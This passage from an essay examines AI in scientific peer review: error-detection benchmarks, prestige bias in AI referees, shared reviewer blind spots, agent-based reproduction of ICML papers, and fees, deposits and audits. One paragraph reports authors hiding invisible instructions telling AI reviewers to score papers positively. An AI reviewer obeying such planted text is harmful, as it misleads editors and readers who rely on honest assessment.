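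These models are now about a year old, and AI has since become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI systems detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The best systems found about 30% in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026, and 99% in July, when the test papers contained one error each. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90. This is strong evidence that AI can check research, at least for the kinds of error in the benchmark. But a system that flagged every sentence would also find every error, so the false alarm rate matters too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms separately, with an older model.

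An AI that is good at finding errors can still be a poor judge of a whole paper. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, showed an AI model an AI review of each paper and had it rewrite the paper. Two AI reviewers had given the original papers average scores of 6.1 and 7.3. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions about 0.45 points higher, although the research had not changed. As in Fourie's model of a journal, authors who can run the referee themselves can improve their result without improving their work. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers, in invisible text, telling AI reviewers to be positive.

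Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71% of the time. Only a fifth of all the conference's reviews were AI-generated, so part of this gap may arise because the human scores average more reviews per paper and are therefore less noisy. Acceptance is also a doubtful standard, because human reviewers helped to decide it.

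### AI referees and famous universities

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two advanced AI referees favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones. The study took a sample of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, varied the prestige attached to each paper, and compared the scores with those from a control version, so the quality of the research could not explain the difference. The AI referees also marked down cautious writing and gave way to confident author replies that contained no new evidence.

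The experiment shows the direction of the bias, but the practical harm depends on how large the bias is for papers near the acceptance threshold. An editor who switched to an AI referee to avoid relying on names could still rely on them without noticing. If many journals used the same model, an unknown author would face the same bias at each one.

This bias is easier to deal with in an AI referee than in a human one. An editor can delete the names and affiliations before the AI reads the paper and turn off the AI's web search, whereas a curious human referee can look up the title. This won't always work, because the model may have seen the preprint in training or may guess the laboratory from the references. But the AI, unlike a human referee, won't remember its first reading, so the editor can also have it review the same paper twice, once with a famous university listed and once with an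 obscure one, and discard the review if the verdict changes.

### When the referees share a mistake

In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Some of this overlap may be a good sign, since two competent reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. But it also suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human does. If three referees each miss an error 40% of the time, all three miss it about 6% of the time when their misses are independent, but 40% of the time when they all miss the same errors.

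Kuhle shows how this could affect a whole field if journals hand refereeing to an AI that prefers papers agreeing with its own answer. In the example, 1,000 careful papers address a yes-or-no question, 80% of them are right, and the AI has the answer wrong. It accepts the 200 papers that share its mistake. If it accepts only 20% of the papers that disagree with it, it accepts 160 of the 800 correct ones. A majority count of the accepted papers then gives the wrong answer, by 200 to 160, even though most of the original papers were right and no author had copied from an AI.

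Papers that do copy the AI's answer make this worse. In the earlier example without a referee, a summary stayed correct until copied papers made up 37.5% of the literature. If careful papers are right with probability *q*, and the referee accepts only a share *r* of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to

1 − 1/[*q*(1 + *r*)].

With *q* at 0.8, that is 16.7% if the referee accepts half of the contrary papers, and zero if it accepts a quarter.

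Kuhle proposes basing summaries on preprints that no AI has refereed, which brings the limit back to 37.5%. Journals would still certify individual papers for human readers. On this view, arXiv's rule that computer science surveys must first pass peer review is a mistake, because it applies the journals' filter to some preprints. The harm seems minor so far, since the rule covers surveys and position papers but not original research.

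The model is probably too pessimistic about good AI referees. It assumes that a contrary paper is equally likely to persuade the referee whether the paper is right or wrong. A referee that reruns the analysis should find good evidence more convincing than bad, so it would let through more of the papers that could correct its mistakes.

### Repeating the experiments

In machine learning, AI agents can run a paper's experiments as well as read it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, organised a contest to test papers this way after they were accepted by ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), contestants had from 15 July to 2 August to use their coding agents to run papers' experiments and publish a log of each attempt. An automated judge decided which claims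 each log confirmed or refuted.

Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people took part and examined 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted. The categories overlap:

| Result | Share of examined papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim confirmed | 51% |
| Every examined claim reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim refuted or disputed | 23% |
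| Independent teams got conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

The first row doesn't mean that the other 49% of papers were wrong. Many attempts were inconclusive because the authors had not released what the agents needed or the agents had tested a claim on too small a scale. Some refutations were also mistaken. But several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers, so the contest did find real errors that referees had missed. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes a spotlight paper at the conference. One of its referees had admitted to not checking all the proofs carefully, and the agents found a mistake in one of them.

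The conflicting results show how much the outcome of a check depends on the choice of test. A forum reply to ProCreations, who came second, counted 405 claims that one agent had confirmed and another had refuted. One was a mathematical claim about a range of settings that included the endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint and found the claim failed there. Another contestant's agent tested mostly smaller values, attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and reported success. The automated judge approved both logs because each supported its own conclusion. Someone who saw only the second log would have thought the claim was true.

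Full reproduction can also be expensive. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks. It completed 105 and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the median cost at about $8,900 a paper, with 17 papers above $100,000. Common reasons for failure included missing files, broken software and models that were no longer online, so the results are stronger evidence of poor documentation than of false claims. At these prices, a journal can't rerun everything it receives, and an author whose experiment is expensive to rerun may still have to rely on reputation.

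Inspecting the code without repeating the whole experiment is a useful compromise. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Code was available for 87, and the system reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of them of medium or high severity. Each report cited specific lines in the paper and the code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the reports and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This kind of AI check reduces reliance on reputation the most, because the editor can look at those lines instead of trusting the AI or the author.

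Efforts by people to reproduce results remain much smaller. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present at NeurIPS in December. Giving people a publication for checking someone else's work is sensible, since referees get almost no credit for their checking.

### Submission fees

If checks remain expensive, recipients can charge a fee to discourage people from sending work that is unlikely to pass one. Suppose an acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author, and a strong paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a weak one 5%. Submitting the strong paper is then worth $1,000 on average, and submitting the weak one $100. A $150 fee would deter only the weak submission, without anyone reading the paper or checking who wrote it.

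The fee also favors authors with more money. A paper mill's customer who needs a publication for a promotion might value it at $5,000, and would pay $150 for a 5% chance of getting it. A doctoral student with a strong paper and no grant might not have $150, which in a poorer country could be a large part of a month's income. A journal can waive the fee for those who can't afford it, but it then has to decide who qualifies. If it asks for a letter from a university, independent researchers are again at a disadvantage because they have no affiliation.

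Achim examines a more precise fee, which rises with the ambition of the project. Extra work used to deter weaker researchers from imitating ambitious projects. The fee now deters them instead, so the editor no longer has to do so by reviewing strong papers less thoroughly. Suppose the better review that an ambitious project gets is worth $900 to a strong researcher and $300 to a weak one, and the extra work now costs each of them only $30. Any additional fee between $270 and $870 will then deter the weak researcher but not the strong one.

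In an example with two types of researcher, Achim shows that such fees let the editor assign reviewers' time as well as if the editor could see every project's quality, provided production costs are low enough. So fees can work best when AI has lowered those costs the most. But researchers in the model differ in project quality, not in wealth. If the strong researcher can't raise $270, the fee excludes the person whose work the editor most wants reviewed. A real editor would also have to guess what a review is worth to each group, and authors would argue about how ambitious their papers are.

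### Refundable deposits

A deposit burdens honest people less. Suppose a software project asks for $50 with every bug report and returns it unless the report is careless. If the maintainers wrongly keep a careful reporter's deposit 2% of the time and keep a careless reporter's 90% of the time, the careful reporter loses an average of $1 per report and the careless one loses $45. A banned reporter who opens a new account has to deposit another $50, which addresses the problem of throwaway accounts that made curl's bans ineffective.

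The rule has to penalise carelessness rather than error, because a skilled researcher can be wrong about a difficult flaw. Telling the two apart takes a maintainer's time, though requiring a working demonstration would make the clearest cases easier. If the project keeps the forfeited money, people who submit reports will suspect it of rejecting them for profit, so it would do better to give the money to charity.

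Even a deposit that is almost always refunded excludes people who don't have the cash or can't make an international payment, including many teenagers who find bugs. Paying it may also reveal the identity of someone who needs to stay anonymous. A person who reports a serious flaw is doing the project a favour, and if reporting is too much trouble, they may publish the flaw or sell it to an attacker instead. A project should therefore at least offer a way to make urgent reports without a deposit.

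### Random audits of trusted submitters

Fees and deposits discourage weak submissions, but they don't help when a trusted author stops checking their work. A recipient can address this by choosing some trusted submissions at random and checking them fully. If careful work always passes and an audit always exposes a skipped check, a submitter who cares only about the expected payoff will do the check when

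*audit rate* × *penalty* > *gain from skipping the check*.

If a researcher saves ten hours, worth $600, by not checking a paper that AI helped to write, and a one-year ban would be as bad as losing $8,000, the journal has to audit more than 7.5% of papers to deter this. If only 30% of unchecked papers contain a mistake that the audit would find, the required rate rises to 25%. The journal could instead ask for evidence of the check, such as notes or test results, but AI can write those too.

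The audits take time away from checking other papers, though perhaps not much. In Kuhle's example with a checking cost of 0.5, readers check 730 papers and trust another 900 without checking them. If they used 90 of those checks to audit a tenth of the trusted papers, they would find about 11 wrong ones. The checks they gave up would each have been worth about twice as much as an audit, and readers would lose roughly 2% of their total benefit. They would recover this loss if the audits kept the trusted authors' error rate from rising by one percentage point. That seems worthwhile, since readers can learn little about an author's present habits from a record earned before AI.

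A larger penalty allows fewer audits, but it won't deter people with nothing to lose, and it is hard on honest people who make mistakes. If 2% of a careful author's papers contain a mistake and the journal audits 7.5% of papers, an author who submits 20 has about a 3% chance of an audit finding a mistake. A year's ban for an honest mistake would be unjust, so the journal should ban authors only for clear evidence of carelessness, such as invented references, and otherwise ask for a correction.

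Recipients can combine audits with cheap automated checks. A journal that can scan references for a few cents a paper should scan every submission, and a court can do the same with linked citations. The journal can then save random audits for checks that need expert time or expensive computing, such as rerunning an experiment. Auditing 90 papers at SAI's median cost would come to about $800,000, which is too much for most journals but perhaps not for a large publisher or a funding agency.

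Audits can burden outsiders more than large laboratories, which can assign someone to assemble the data and code. A researcher working alone might lose a week to this, and the auditor could pay for that time if the work passes. Papers also have to be selected for audit at random, preferably by a method that people outside the journal can verify, because an editor who picks them by hand may spare famous authors, whose work would not otherwise be checked.
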